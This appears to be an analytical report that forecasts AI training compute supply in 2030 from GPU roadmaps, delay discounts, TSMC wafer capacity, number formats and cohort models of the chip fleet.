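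The analyst firms SemiAnalysis and TrendForce agree on the move to two dies. James, whose article is based mainly on SemiAnalysis's account, attributes the move to manufacturing concerns, while TrendForce cites packaging constraints. Their explanation is plausible because a four-die package would need 7.5 to 8 reticles of interposer, and TSMC's current production has reached only about five. Nvidia has not published a revised specification.

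The change halves the compute per package but not per wafer, so a forecast that multiplies a fixed number of Rubin Ultra packages by 100 PFLOP/s would now be twice as high as it should be.

Rubin Ultra's memory is less settled. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* reports that Nvidia has tested versions with as little as 192 GB, some of them using HBM4 instead of the newer HBM4E, because memory is scarce. Going from 1 TB to 192 GB would cut memory per package by 81%. The package would also have half as many dies, so memory per die would fall by 62%.

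The smallest version would have a third less memory than today's Rubin. That would make large models harder to fit, but if HBM limits production, it could let Nvidia make more GPUs, because the memory for two Rubins at 288 GB each is enough for three Rubin Ultras at 192 GB each. Nvidia may be testing small configurations for this reason, and it could still choose a larger one for training.

The dispute over Kyber began on 5 July 2026, when SemiAnalysis wrote that the rack had slipped by more than 12 months to 2028. James describes the part at fault, a circuit board that Nvidia calls the orthogonal backplane. It sits between the compute trays and the switch trays and carries all the NVLink traffic in the rack. Trade analyses describe the board as almost one square metre in area, with 78 layers made by laminating three 26-layer sections.

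Signals weaken as they cross such a board. Its copper lines are at most 25 micrometres apart, and their electrical resistance to fast signals must stay within 5% of its target for the links to work. Using separate cables instead would take more than 20,000 of them, compared with about 5,000 in the Vera Rubin rack.

SemiAnalysis also reported that Nvidia had dropped NVL72x2, a stopgap that would have joined two current racks back to back, because its largest customers did not want to operate the pair as one machine. The eight-rack NVL576 depends on optical links that may not be ready for high volume. If these accounts are right, the largest widely available Rubin Ultra domain in 2027 will have 72 packages, the same as today's.

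Nvidia told Tom's Hardware, "Our roadmap is intact", and gave no details when James asked for more. Nvidia might have meant the original dates or a schedule it had already revised. Mujtaba read the statement as a denial, but the version in the headline of Mujtaba's article mentions only the "chip roadmap". Nvidia could deliver the Rubin Ultra chip in 2027 and the Kyber rack a year later without contradicting that version. Ten days after the report, Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin but did not address Kyber (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*).

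SemiAnalysis gave a specific technical cause, and Nvidia's reply was too general to rebut it, so 2028 is the better planning date for Kyber. A delay to 2028 should have little effect on the supply of compute, because Nvidia can put two-die Rubin Ultras into its current rack design. It would lose only the additional utilization that a larger NVLink domain provides.

### AMD, Google, Amazon and Intel

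| Product | Announced | Promised | Outcome | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI325X | June 2024 | Late 2024, with 288 GB | Shipped late 2024, with 256 GB | Confirmed |
| AMD MI355X | June 2024 | 2025 | Shipped mid-2025 | Confirmed |
| Google Trillium | May 2024 | Late 2024 | Available December 2024 | Confirmed |
| Google Ironwood | April 2025 | Late 2025 | Available November 2025 | Confirmed |
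| Amazon Trainium2 | November 2023 | 2024 | Available December 2024 | Confirmed |
| Amazon Trainium3 | December 2024 | Late 2025 | Available December 2025 | Confirmed |
| Intel Gaudi 3 | April 2024 | Third quarter of 2024 | Launched September 2024 | Confirmed |
| Intel Falcon Shores | February 2022 | 2024 | Moved to 2025, then cancelled | Confirmed |

AMD's record on specifications resembles Nvidia's. It cut the MI325X's planned memory by 11%, but the MI355X shipped with 5.0 PFLOP/s of FP8 compute, up from the 4.6 first announced. AMD also raised the MI455X's memory bandwidth from 19.6 TB/s in its 2025 preview to 23.3 TB/s.

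Google and Amazon look punctual partly because they announce late. Google presented Trillium and Ironwood only seven months before customers could rent them, when the chips already existed. Amazon gives about a year's notice and has tended to launch in the last month before its deadline. A cloud launch is also weak evidence of volume, because Google can use its own TPUs for months before it rents them out, and Amazon can open a service with few chips.

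Intel planned to release Falcon Shores in 2024 with CPU and GPU circuits in one package. It later dropped the CPU and moved the chip to 2025, then announced in January 2025 that it would use the chip only for internal testing. Gaudi 3 launched on time, but Intel missed its 2024 target of $500 million in Gaudi sales. Forecasters who study only Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon will underestimate the risk of cancellation, because those are companies whose chips succeeded.

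### A discount for delays

How much compute a delay costs depends on what TSMC makes in the meantime. If the previous generation fills the gap die for die, the fraction of the year's output lost is

**loss = fraction of the year delayed × (1 − 1 / gain of the new die over the old one)**

Rubin provides 1.6 times as much BF16 compute as Blackwell. If Rubin is delayed by six months in a year when it would otherwise have used all the wafers, the compute produced that year falls by 0.5 × (1 − 1/1.6), or about 19%. In FP8, where Rubin provides about 2.2 times as much compute in real training, the loss is 27%.

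The calculation assumes that Blackwell dies are available, but TSMC makes them on separate 5-nanometre lines. If those lines are already full, TSMC can't make more Blackwells, however many 3-nanometre wafers become free. This is the main difference from 2024, when Hopper could stand in for Blackwell.

| What replaces Rubin for six months | BF16 loss | Loss in FP8 training |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell, one die for each Rubin die | 19% | 27% |
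| Blackwell, using the same number of CoWoS wafers | 8% | 20% |
| Blackwell for half of the gap | 34% | 39% |
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |

The second row applies when packaging is scarce and Blackwell dies are plentiful. Blackwell's smaller package then lets TSMC make more GPUs from the same CoWoS wafers, which offsets part of the loss.

In practice, TSMC would not leave the 3-nanometre lines idle. It could make more Trainium3s, for example, if Amazon wanted them and had the memory. With the die size assumed earlier, a Trainium3 wafer provides about 45% as much BF16 throughput as a Rubin wafer, so the loss over the year would be 27%. But a wafer takes months to process, and another designer would need notice to use the capacity.

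A problem in the chip can reduce supply more than a problem in the rack. If Nvidia has to change the chip, as it did with Blackwell's mask, TSMC may have to discard wafers or stop starting new ones. If the problem is in the rack, TSMC can keep making dies for Nvidia to ship later, so most of the chips still reach the installed base, though they lose operating time in the year of the delay.

To discount current roadmaps based on this record, a forecaster has to assign probabilities to delays of different lengths. Four Nvidia generations are too few to estimate these statistically, so the weights below are judgments. Products within about 18 months of release get a higher chance of being on time, because Blackwell was the only one of the four that was clearly late. Products further from release get a higher chance of a full year's delay, because of X100 and Kyber.

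| Delay | Release within 18 months | Release further away |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 35% |
| Three months | 25% | 25% |
| Six months | 10% | 20% |
| Twelve months | 5% | 20% |
| **Average delay** | **2.0 months** | **4.4 months** |
| BF16 loss if the older chip fills the gap | 6% | 14% |
| Loss in FP8 training if the older chip fills the gap | 9% | 20% |
| Loss if nothing fills the gap | 16% | 36% |

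The percentage losses assume that future generations will bring the same gains as Rubin did over Blackwell. They apply to the first year in which the new chip would have taken over production. The loss is smaller in the launch year, since most of that year's chips are from the older generation anyway. If the affected year's chips provide 40% of the installed compute, a 14% loss in that year's output lowers the total by about 6%.

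Nvidia's announced arithmetic speeds need no general discount once they are converted to dense, per-die figures, because delivered FP8 and BF16 speeds have stayed within about 5% of those announced. Bandwidth figures need a 10 to 15% deduction while a chip's specifications are still preliminary. That deduction doesn't account for a shortfall in volume like the one in Rubin forecasts for 2026, so estimates of wafer and packaging output need a separate range.

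## Projecting from Rubin to the chips of 2030

Nvidia has published no throughput figure for any chip after Rubin Ultra, so forecasters have to extrapolate the speed of chips TSMC will make in 2029 and 2030. The simplest method is to measure growth from the H100 to Rubin and assume it continues at the same rate for four more years. The result depends mostly on which throughput figure they extrapolate.

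| Measure, in dense PFLOP/s | H100, 2022 | Rubin, 2026 | Growth per year | Gain over Rubin by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 per die | 0.99 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2 |
| BF16 per package | 0.99 | 4 | 1.4 | 4 |
| FP8 per die | 1.98 | 8.75 | 1.45 | 4.4 |
| Fastest training format per package | 1.98 (FP8) | 35 (NVFP4) | 2.05 | 18 |

Growth between the same two chips correctly extrapolates to about 620 PFLOP/s for a 2030 package if we use the last row, and to 4 PFLOP/s in BF16 for each of its dies if we use the first.

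Projections from longer trends differ. Epoch AI finds that 16-bit performance per chip has grown 36% a year, which would give a 3.4-fold gain in four years. It estimates that performance per dollar has grown 49% a year, which would give a 4.9-fold gain. Performance per dollar suits forecasts based on spending but not those based on wafers, because chip prices can change without any change in the silicon.

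Even BF16 throughput per die has grown unevenly, rising about 12% a year from the H100 to Blackwell and 26% a year from Blackwell to Rubin. Four years of growth at those rates would multiply it by 1.6 or 2.6.

### Gains that can recur and gains that run out

The 18-fold gain is the product of four factors.

| Change from H100 to Rubin | Factor | Can it continue? |
|---|---|---|
| More BF16 throughput per die | 2.0 | Yes, with new processes and designs |
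| FP8 throughput growing faster than BF16 | 2.2 | Only by giving 8-bit circuits more of the die |
| Two compute dies instead of one | 2.0 | Yes, but it adds nothing per wafer |
| 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit | 2.0 | Only if training works below 4 bits |

Only the first factor raises throughput in every format without using more silicon. TSMC's density and speed figures account for a factor of 1.5 to 1.7 within it, depending on how close the H100's process was to the original N5. The remaining factor of 1.2 to 1.35 came from Nvidia's design and from higher power, which rose 1.7-fold per square millimetre. Some of the design gain cannot be repeated, because Nvidia can move the NVLink circuits off the compute die only once.

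Nvidia also has almost no area left to take from other functions, since it already cut nearly all of the FP64 and INT8 throughput from B300. It could still widen the FP8 circuits, but with 15% of the work in BF16, doubling Rubin's FP8 rate would raise training throughput by a factor of only 1.4.

Packages can keep growing for longer. TSMC (2026) plans to produce a 14-reticle package in 2028 with about ten large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks, and an even larger one in 2029. A package with ten dies would be five times as fast as one with two of the same dies, but each compute wafer would provide no more computing power. Each die would take up 1.4 reticles of interposer instead of Rubin's 2, so the same interposer area would support somewhat more compute. But each die would have two memory stacks instead of four. Growth on this scale is also uncertain. Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia reportedly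 cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* that Nvidia had gone back to two dies for its next chip.

### Could training go below 4 bits?

The best argument for smaller number formats is that the optimal precision has fallen before. Early scaling laws put it at 7 to 8 bits, and *QuEST* lowered it to about 4 with a better training method. *QuEST* also trained models stably with 1-bit weights and activations, although 4 bits was more efficient.

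Rubin can already store weights in about 3 bits each. Ibarra and colleagues describe a mode in which each weight is a 3-bit index into a table of eight FP8 values. Each block of 512 weights shares one 64-bit table, so storage comes to 3 + 64/512 = 3.125 bits per weight. The eight values don't have to be evenly spaced, so software can place more of them where weights are common, which may preserve more accuracy than a fixed 3-bit grid.

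This mode saves memory but doesn't reduce the arithmetic. After looking up a weight, the chip multiplies in FP8, at half its NVFP4 rate. The backward pass in training requires transposing the weight matrix, which the mode can't do. Software would also have to fit new tables as the weights changed during training. The mode is therefore evidence about inference more than about training.

The possible speedup is small in any case. An FP4 multiplier combines only four pairs of bits, so shrinking it further would save little area compared with the circuits that add up and scale the products. Suppose Nvidia nevertheless doubled Rubin's NVFP4 rate with a 2-bit format. With 15% of operations still in BF16, the time per unit of work would fall from

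**0.85 / 35 + 0.15 / 4 = 0.062** to **0.85 / 70 + 0.15 / 4 = 0.050**

which is a speedup of 1.24. By the exchange rate estimated earlier for 4-bit training, an additional loss gap of about 0.7% would cancel it. If only the forward pass could use 2 bits, as in *QuEST*'s approach of rounding the forward pass alone, the speedup would be 1.07.

New number formats also take time to adopt. Nvidia shipped its first FP4 chips in late 2024 but published its largest 4-bit training run only in 2026. If a chip introduced a smaller format in 2028, developers might not trust it for their largest runs until about 2030. A central forecast should therefore include no gain from formats below 4 bits, and a high case no more than 10%.

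### What is known about Feynman

Feynman will matter more to the 2030 supply than any chip launched that year, but Nvidia has announced few details that help a forecaster.

| Feature | Information so far | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 2028 | Announced |
| Process | TSMC's A16 | Reported |
| Stacked dies | Yes, but the contents of each layer are unknown | Announced |
| Memory | Custom HBM | Announced |
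| NVLink | Copper and optical versions, up to 1,152 packages | Announced |
| Compute dies per package | Unknown | Not announced |
| Throughput | Unknown | Not announced |

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tipped to be TSMC's first A16 customer, ahead of Apple* cites a Commercial Times report that Nvidia will be the first company to use TSMC's A16 process. The process moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front. 快科技's *英伟达加速推进下代芯片架构* (2026), citing supply-chain sources, also reports that Nvidia will use A16 and expects Feynman in the second half of 2028.

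Stacking could add compute in two ways. The Next Platform suggests that Nvidia may stack only cache memory, leaving more room for processor cores on the main die. heise's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM* notes that memory gives off little heat, which makes this kind of stack easier to cool. Ibarra and colleagues instead expect a design like the one AMD has used since the MI300X, with compute dies on top of base dies.

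In the second design, Nvidia would move the circuits that connect to HBM, which take up about 16% of a Rubin compute die, to a base die underneath. It could then fit 1 / 0.84 = 1.19 times as much compute on the top die, but each top die would need a base die of about the same size. Stacking can therefore distort a count of silicon, because throughput would rise 19% per wafer of top dies but fall 40% per wafer if base dies are counted too. The forecast should use the 19% gain only if TSMC makes the base dies on a process with spare capacity. As with the NVLink move, Nvidia can make this gain only once.

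Stacking capacity looks adequate so far. According to 快科技, TSMC plans capacity of 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027; its earlier target was 20,000 by the end of 2026. If each wafer yielded 40 large stacks, the planned capacity would produce 24 million stacks a year. Morgan Stanley's forecast of 5.4 million Nvidia chips for 2026 implies about 11 million compute dies. But Nvidia will have to share the capacity with AMD and others.

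Custom HBM changes who designs the logic that controls the memory. heise explains that memory makers have so far put this logic in a base die under each stack, using processes specialized for memory. Nvidia could instead design it and have TSMC make it as part of the GPU. That might improve bandwidth, but the logic would take up space on Nvidia's own dies. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) estimates more than 1 TB of memory per package, a figure that predates the reported cuts to Rubin Ultra.

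Optical links add no peak throughput, but their efficiency and latency gains could help utilization in very large domains. TSMC says that putting its optical engine inside the package doubles power efficiency and cuts latency tenfold compared with a pluggable module on the circuit board. Patel and colleagues report that Huang described the 1,152-GPU system as "all CPO", meaning optical throughout, while NVIDIA mentions optical links only between racks. They warn that the plan will probably change.

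Two other reports concern factory output more than chip speed. TechNews' *輝達 Feynman 晶片有望搶頭香* (2026) cites analyst Ming-Chi Kuo's forecast that TSMC will start volume production on panels in the second half of 2028 to lower the cost of packages larger than 9.5 reticles. *Intel Foundry Securing Packaging & Wafer Deal With NVIDIA* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that Intel may supply packaging and wafers for Feynman. If the deal is confirmed, Intel's capacity would add to TSMC's.

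### What the coming processes can provide

TSMC publishes the gains it expects from each new process. A design can use a process's full speed gain or its full power saving, but not both.

| Step | Speed at equal power | Power at equal speed | Chip density |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3E to N2P | +18% | −36% | 1.15 |
| N2P to A16 | +8 to 10% | −15 to 20% | 1.07 to 1.10 |
| A16 to A12, assumed | +10 to 15% | −25 to 30% | 1.2 |

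TSMC has given no figures for A12. Tom's Hardware expects it to improve on A16 about as much as A14 improves on N2 (*TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029*, 2026), so the last row uses the gains of A14 over N2. TSMC plans volume production of A16 in 2027 and A12 in 2029, following its policy of offering a new process for AI chips every two years. This schedule would suit Feynman on A16 in 2028 and, if A12 is ready on time, a successor on A12 in 2030.

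Rubin reportedly uses N3P, which is already 4% denser and 5% faster than N3E. Going from N3P to A16 should therefore multiply density by about 1.2 and speed by 1.21 to 1.24. If Nvidia filled the extra space with arithmetic circuits and used the full speed gain, throughput per die would rise by a factor of 1.44 to 1.50. The next table compares the middle of that range with the gain Feynman would need to continue each trend for two years.

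| Trend | Gain needed over Rubin | Still needed after the process gain |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 per die | 1.4 | Nothing |
| BF16 per package | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| FP8 per die | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Fastest format per package | 4.2 | 2.9 |

Improvements in the manufacturing process alone could sustain the trend in BF16 throughput per die. To continue the trend for the fastest number format, Nvidia would need almost six compute dies in each package instead of two, or a combination of more dies and faster low-precision circuits.

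TSMC's figures may be optimistic for a GPU. A summary of a TSMC paper from the VLSI Symposium (2026) puts A16's advantage over N2P at "up to 10%", measured on an ARM processor core.

Power is the larger problem. If Nvidia uses A16's full speed gain, each circuit draws as much power as before, but the die has 1.2 times as many circuits and so draws about 1.2 times as much power. Throughput per watt would rise only 1.21- to 1.24-fold in two years, while the FP8 trend of 28% a year requires a 1.64-fold rise. If Nvidia instead kept Rubin's clock speed, throughput per watt could rise about 1.7-fold, but throughput per die would rise only 1.2-fold. A16 can sustain the trend per die or the trend per watt, but not both, and Nvidia will probably choose something in between.

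Adding the assumed step to A12 gives a 2030 die 1.9 to 2.1 times as fast as Rubin's. This is close to the twofold gain from extrapolating BF16 performance per die, but the die would draw over 40% more power. At Rubin's maximum power density, a two-die package would need roughly 3,300 W. To keep power at Rubin's level, each circuit would have to use about 30% less power. Based on TSMC's figures, this would lower the clock speed by about 13%, making the die 1.7 times as fast as Rubin's.

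A twofold gain per die by 2030 is therefore a reasonable central estimate, with 1.7-fold as the low case. Repeating the design improvements of the past four years would raise the gain to between 2.4-fold and 2.7-fold. For Feynman, the central estimate is a 1.4-fold gain per die.

### The 2030 fleet as a mix of cohorts

Most of the chips running in 2030 will be older than that year's newest design. To estimate their combined speed, a forecaster can treat each year's production as a cohort:

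**contribution = dies made × average speed × fraction of 2030 in service**

The example below sets 2026 production at 100 dies and assumes it grows 30% a year, a placeholder for a separate wafer forecast. Speeds are per die in FP8 training, with Rubin set to 1. Blackwell's speed is 0.45, Rubin Ultra's is 1, Feynman's is 1.4 and that of Feynman's successor is 2.

Each new design makes up 15% of dies in its launch year and 80% in the next. For comparison, Epoch AI found that Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July 2026, and that Rubin made up 19% of data center revenue in the following quarter. A new chip can then replace its predecessor quickly. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that B300 already brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue, about six months after it shipped.

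| Year made | Dies | Mix | Average speed | Fraction of 2030 in service | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100 | 85% Blackwell, 15% Rubin | 0.53 | 1 | 53 | 6% |
| 2027 | 130 | 20% Blackwell, 80% Rubin | 0.89 | 1 | 116 | 14% |
| 2028 | 169 | 85% Rubin, 15% Feynman | 1.06 | 1 | 179 | 21% |
| 2029 | 220 | 20% Rubin, 80% Feynman | 1.32 | 1 | 290 | 34% |
| 2030 | 286 | 85% Feynman, 15% successor | 1.49 | 0.5 on average | 206 | 24% |
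| Total | | | | | 844 | |

The 2030 cohort is larger and faster than the 2029 cohort but contributes less, because its chips run for only half the year on average. If Nvidia launches the successor in July and its chips enter service evenly until December, they run for an average of three months that year and contribute 286 × 15% × 2 × 0.25 = 21, or 2.5% of the total.

If TSMC made Feynmans instead of those chips, the Feynmans would still contribute 15, so launching the successor raises the year's supply by only 6, or less than 1%. Doubling the successor's speed again would add another 2.5%.

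Feynman provides 55% of the total and Rubin 36%. If Feynman were no faster per die than Rubin, the total would fall by 16%. A one-year delay to both Feynman and its successor would lower it by about 10%. Forecasters should therefore spend more effort on estimating Feynman's speed and launch date than on its successor.

The average running die in the fleet is only 1.1 times as fast as a Rubin die. Assuming that every die is as fast as the successor would overstate the supply by 80%.

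### Service life and retirement

The example assumes that every chip made since 2026 still works in 2030. If 3% of chips failed permanently each year, the total would fall by about 4%. Retiring chips after four years would lower the total by 3%, because the 2026 chips would leave service over the course of 2030. Retiring them after three years would lower it by 13%, because all the 2026 chips would be gone and the 2027 chips would lose half their running time that year.

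Large cloud companies have generally spread the cost of their servers over five or six years in their accounts, but this doesn't determine when they switch the chips off. An old GPU is worth running as long as it earns more than its electricity, space and maintenance cost, even after its owner has written off the purchase price.

How much retirement matters depends on how fast supply is growing. If the compute added each year grows by a steady factor g, then

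**share of compute from chips more than n years old = 1 / gⁿ**

At the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, chips more than four years old provide less than 3% of the total. At 1.5-fold a year, close to the rate in the later years of the example, they provide 20%.

If yearly additions grew 2.5-fold a year until 2026, all the chips made before then would add only about 35 to the total of 844, even if every one still worked. Most of them will probably have moved to inference or other lighter work by 2030.

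If power were scarce, owners would retire older chips sooner. The Blackwells made in 2026 and 2027 provide 6% of the example's compute, and Rubins could provide 1.3 to 1.5 times as much with the same electricity. Replacing all those Blackwells would therefore raise the total by 2 to 3%, if their owners could get enough new chips.

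## Calculating training compute supply in 2030

With 60 usable dies per wafer, 100,000 wafers of Rubin dies have a combined BF16 peak of 1.2 × 10²² FLOP/s. Running all year at 35% utilization, they perform about 1.3 × 10²⁹ operations. Based on the earlier steps, 40 usable dies per wafer is more realistic than 60, BF16 training achieves closer to 30% of peak, and developers can do most of the work in FP8 instead of BF16.

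| 100,000 wafers of Rubin dies | FLOP in a year |
|---|---|
| 60 dies per wafer, all BF16, 35% utilization | 1.3 × 10²⁹ |
| 40 dies per wafer | 8.8 × 10²⁸ |
| 30% utilization | 7.6 × 10²⁸ |
| 85% of the work in FP8, 25% utilization | 1.8 × 10²⁹ |

The last row is the starting point for 2030. It is convenient to call this amount of work one Rubin-year.

### Three cases with wafer output held fixed

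Suppose TSMC makes 100,000 wafers of AI compute dies every year from 2026 to 2030 and only the designs change. With the speeds and running times from the cohort example, the fleet's work in 2030 comes to

**0.53 + 0.89 + 1.06 + 1.32 + 0.72 = 4.5 Rubin-years**

The table varies the speed of later designs along with four other inputs.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | All BF16 | 85% FP8 | 85% NVFP4, less 13% for lost quality |
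| Utilization | 20% | 25% | 35% |
| Sustained PFLOP/s per Rubin die | 0.4 | 1.45 | 2.5 |
| Speed of Feynman and its successor (Rubin = 1) | 1.3 and 1.7 | 1.4 and 2.0 | 1.6 and 2.5 |
| Fleet's work, in Rubin-years | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Vendor mix | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Delay to Feynman and its successor | 0.90 (12 months) | 0.96 (4.4 months) | 1 (none) |
| **FLOP in 2030** | **1.4 × 10²⁹** | **6.3 × 10²⁹** | **1.4 × 10³⁰** |

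Each vendor factor is the fleet's peak FP8 throughput per gigabyte of memory, relative to Rubin's, when Nvidia has 40%, 60% or 80% of the HBM. The calculation uses gigabytes as a proxy for wafers because AMD, Google and Amazon don't publish their die areas.

For the middle case, the full multiplication is

**100,000 wafers × 40 dies × 1.45 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds × 4.5 × 0.8 × 0.96 = 6.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP**

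The high case is about ten times the low case. A factor of 6 comes from the sustained speed assumed for a Rubin die, which Nvidia already sells. The speeds assumed for Feynman and its successor add only about 10%. The low case should be about 4% higher, because Blackwell is closer to Rubin's speed in BF16 than in FP8.

### Adding the growth in wafers

TSMC already makes far more than 100,000 such wafers a year. Morgan Stanley's forecast of 5.4 million Nvidia chips for 2026 implies about 11 million dies. If Nvidia uses 60% of the total, all designers together use the equivalent of 18 million large dies, or 450,000 wafers at 40 dies each.

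Sales data support this estimate. Eighteen million dies, 85% Blackwell and 15% Rubin, have about the same dense 8-bit throughput as 31 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier. That implies sales of about 13 million in 2025. If sales grew 2.5-fold in 2026, they would reach 33 million.

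For growth after 2026, the table applies a constant yearly rate to the middle case and compares the wafers needed in 2030 with TSMC's likely capacity. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that TSMC could make 2.2 million 5- and 3-nanometre wafers a year and that leading-edge output would grow by 5 to 20% a year. That gives 2.9 to 6.6 million wafers in 2030.

| Growth in AI wafers per year | Factor for 2030 supply | AI wafers in 2030 | Share of leading-edge capacity |
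|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.45 million | 7–15% |
| 15% | 1.4 | 0.8 million | 12–27% |
| 30% | 1.9 | 1.3 million | 20–44% |
| 60% | 3.3 | 2.9 million | 45–100% |

The factor is smaller than the growth in yearly output because chips from earlier, smaller years still do much of the work in 2030.

Growth of 30% a year is a reasonable middle value. At 60% a year, AI chips would take between half and all of the leading-edge wafers in 2030, and phone and PC makers would have to give up most of theirs. In 2024, Epoch AI projected that output of GPU dies would grow by 30 to 100% a year. The upper end, doubling every year, would require 7.2 million wafers in 2030 if it started from 2026 output, more than the highest capacity estimate. It looked more plausible in 2024, when the 2 million H100s expected that year needed only about 5% of TSMC's 5-nanometre capacity.

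| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 wafers a year, FLOP in 2030 | 1.4 × 10²⁹ | 6.3 × 10²⁹ | 1.4 × 10³⁰ |
| Actual output in 2026 | × 4.5 | × 4.5 | × 4.5 |
| Wafer growth | × 1.4 | × 1.9 | × 3.3 |
| **FLOP supply in 2030** | **9 × 10²⁹** | **5.3 × 10³⁰** | **2 × 10³¹** |

At 3.3 kW per package, the middle case needs about 300 GW by the end of 2030, including power for chips sold before 2026. AI power capacity would reach about that level if it grew 58% a year from 30 GW. The high case needs about 500 GW, so that growth rate would reduce its total to roughly 1.2 × 10³¹.

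### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their middle values. The last column gives the ratio of the higher result to the lower one.

| Input | Values tested | FLOP supply in 2030, × 10³⁰ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization in FP8 | 15% to 40% | 3.2–8.5 | 2.7 |
| Number format | All BF16 to mostly NVFP4 | 2.2–5.8 | 2.6 |
| Wafer growth per year | 15% to 60% | 3.9–9.3 | 2.4 |
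| Output in 2026 | 25% lower to 25% higher | 4.0–6.6 | 1.7 |
| Time from shipment to operation | Six months to none | 4.1–5.3 | 1.3 |
| Vendor mix | Nvidia at 40% to 80% | 4.6–6.0 | 1.3 |
| Retirement | After three years to none | 4.6–5.3 | 1.1 |
| Speed of Feynman and its successor | Low to high | 5.1–5.8 | 1.1 |
| Delay to both | 12 months to none | 5.0–5.5 | 1.1 |

The ranking depends on how wide a range each input gets. The 25% range for 2026 output is a judgment. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, gives most individual chips a 90% range of about 1.5-fold in either direction, but errors for different chips should partly cancel in the total.

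Chips add to the compute supply only after they are installed. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation took three months, and about 12 million if it took six. In 2030, a three-month installation delay would lower the middle estimate by about 12%.

The low and high cases overstate the uncertainty because the inputs are unlikely to all be low or all be high together. If the inputs vary independently, combining their effects by taking the square root of the sum of their squared logarithms gives a range of about 1.7 × 10³⁰ to 1.2 × 10³¹ FLOP. The upper end falls to about 9 × 10³⁰ FLOP if a power shortage prevents any gain from extra chips.

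Measuring Rubin's throughput in long training runs would therefore narrow the forecast range more than better information about Feynman would.

### How much of the supply goes to training

Splitting the supply between training and inference requires assumptions about AI companies. If the leading developers control 60% of the world's AI compute in 2030 and use half of it for training, training would get 30% of the supply, or about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

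The 60% figure depends on these developers continuing to increase their share. Epoch AI estimates that the five with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI labs at Google and Meta) had less than half of the operating total at the end of 2025, with OpenAI alone at 10 to 15%. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with a combined 20% and grew a third faster than the world total, they would reach about 80% within five years. Some increase is likely because their compute spending is rising quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

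The largest single run gets a smaller part. In 2024, Epoch AI assumed that one developer would own 10 to 40% of the chips, use about 80% of them for training, and run them for two to nine months. With a 20% share and six months, a run can use

**0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 8% of the year's supply**

or about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP in the middle case. The lowest and highest of those assumptions give 7 × 10²⁸ and 1.3 × 10³⁰, an 18-fold difference. The size of the largest run is therefore more uncertain than the total supply, and the added uncertainty has nothing to do with chips.

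Recent runs have used much less than 8%. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimates that a frontier training run occupied about 2.5% of installed capacity while it was running. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, compared with 2.5-fold a year for new chip capacity. If both rates continued, a run's share would double every year and reach 80% in 2030.

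### Four common errors and their size

Each of the following mistakes can make a Rubin-based forecast too high.

| Error | Example | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Using sparse throughput | 50 PFLOP/s in NVFP4 instead of 35 | 1.4-fold |
| Treating a larger package as a gain | Four dies per package from the same number of packages | 2-fold |
| Counting rack gains twice | Adding 20% to throughput measured in a rack | 1.2-fold |
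| Mixing formats in H100-equivalents | Rubin's NVFP4 rate divided by the H100's FP8 rate | 2-fold |

Sparse figures do more damage for Blackwell, because its sparse FP8 rate is twice the dense one.

Converting chips to H100-equivalents requires the most care, because the result can depend on the number format. Epoch AI uses dense 8-bit throughput and explains that the format usually matters little, since halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed. Rubin is an exception, equal to 4.0 H100s in BF16 but 8.8 in FP8. Dividing its NVFP4 rate by the H100's FP8 rate gives 17.7, but that compares 4-bit arithmetic on Rubin with 8-bit arithmetic on the H100.

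The central estimate is that each Rubin sustains 2.9 PFLOP/s in training. Multiplying its H100-equivalents by the 0.4 PFLOP/s that an H100 sustains gives a higher figure. With the correct FP8 conversion, the result is 3.5 PFLOP/s, which is 20% too high because Rubin achieves a smaller fraction of its peak than the H100 does. With the incorrect conversion of 17.7 H100-equivalents, the result is 7.1 PFLOP/s, more than twice the central estimate.

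Together, the four errors in the table would overstate supply almost sevenfold, raising the middle estimate from 5.3 × 10³⁰ to 3.6 × 10³¹, far above the high case.

### Published forecasts and the chip gains they assume

The best-known forecast, published by Epoch AI in 2024, projected enough manufacturing capacity to devote about 100 million H100-equivalents to a single training run in 2030, which would allow a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The range was 20 million to 400 million, or 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The report also gives 100 million as the total world supply needed for a smaller run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, if one developer could obtain a fifth of it. Confusing this total with the number of chips available for a single run would cause an error of about a factor of five.

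The wafer-based estimate of the number of chips is consistent with the first figure. In the middle case, the chips running in 2030 have a combined peak 8-bit performance equal to about 525 million H100s, averaged over the year. A developer with 20% of that capacity, using 80% of its share for training, would have the equivalent of about 84 million H100s for training.

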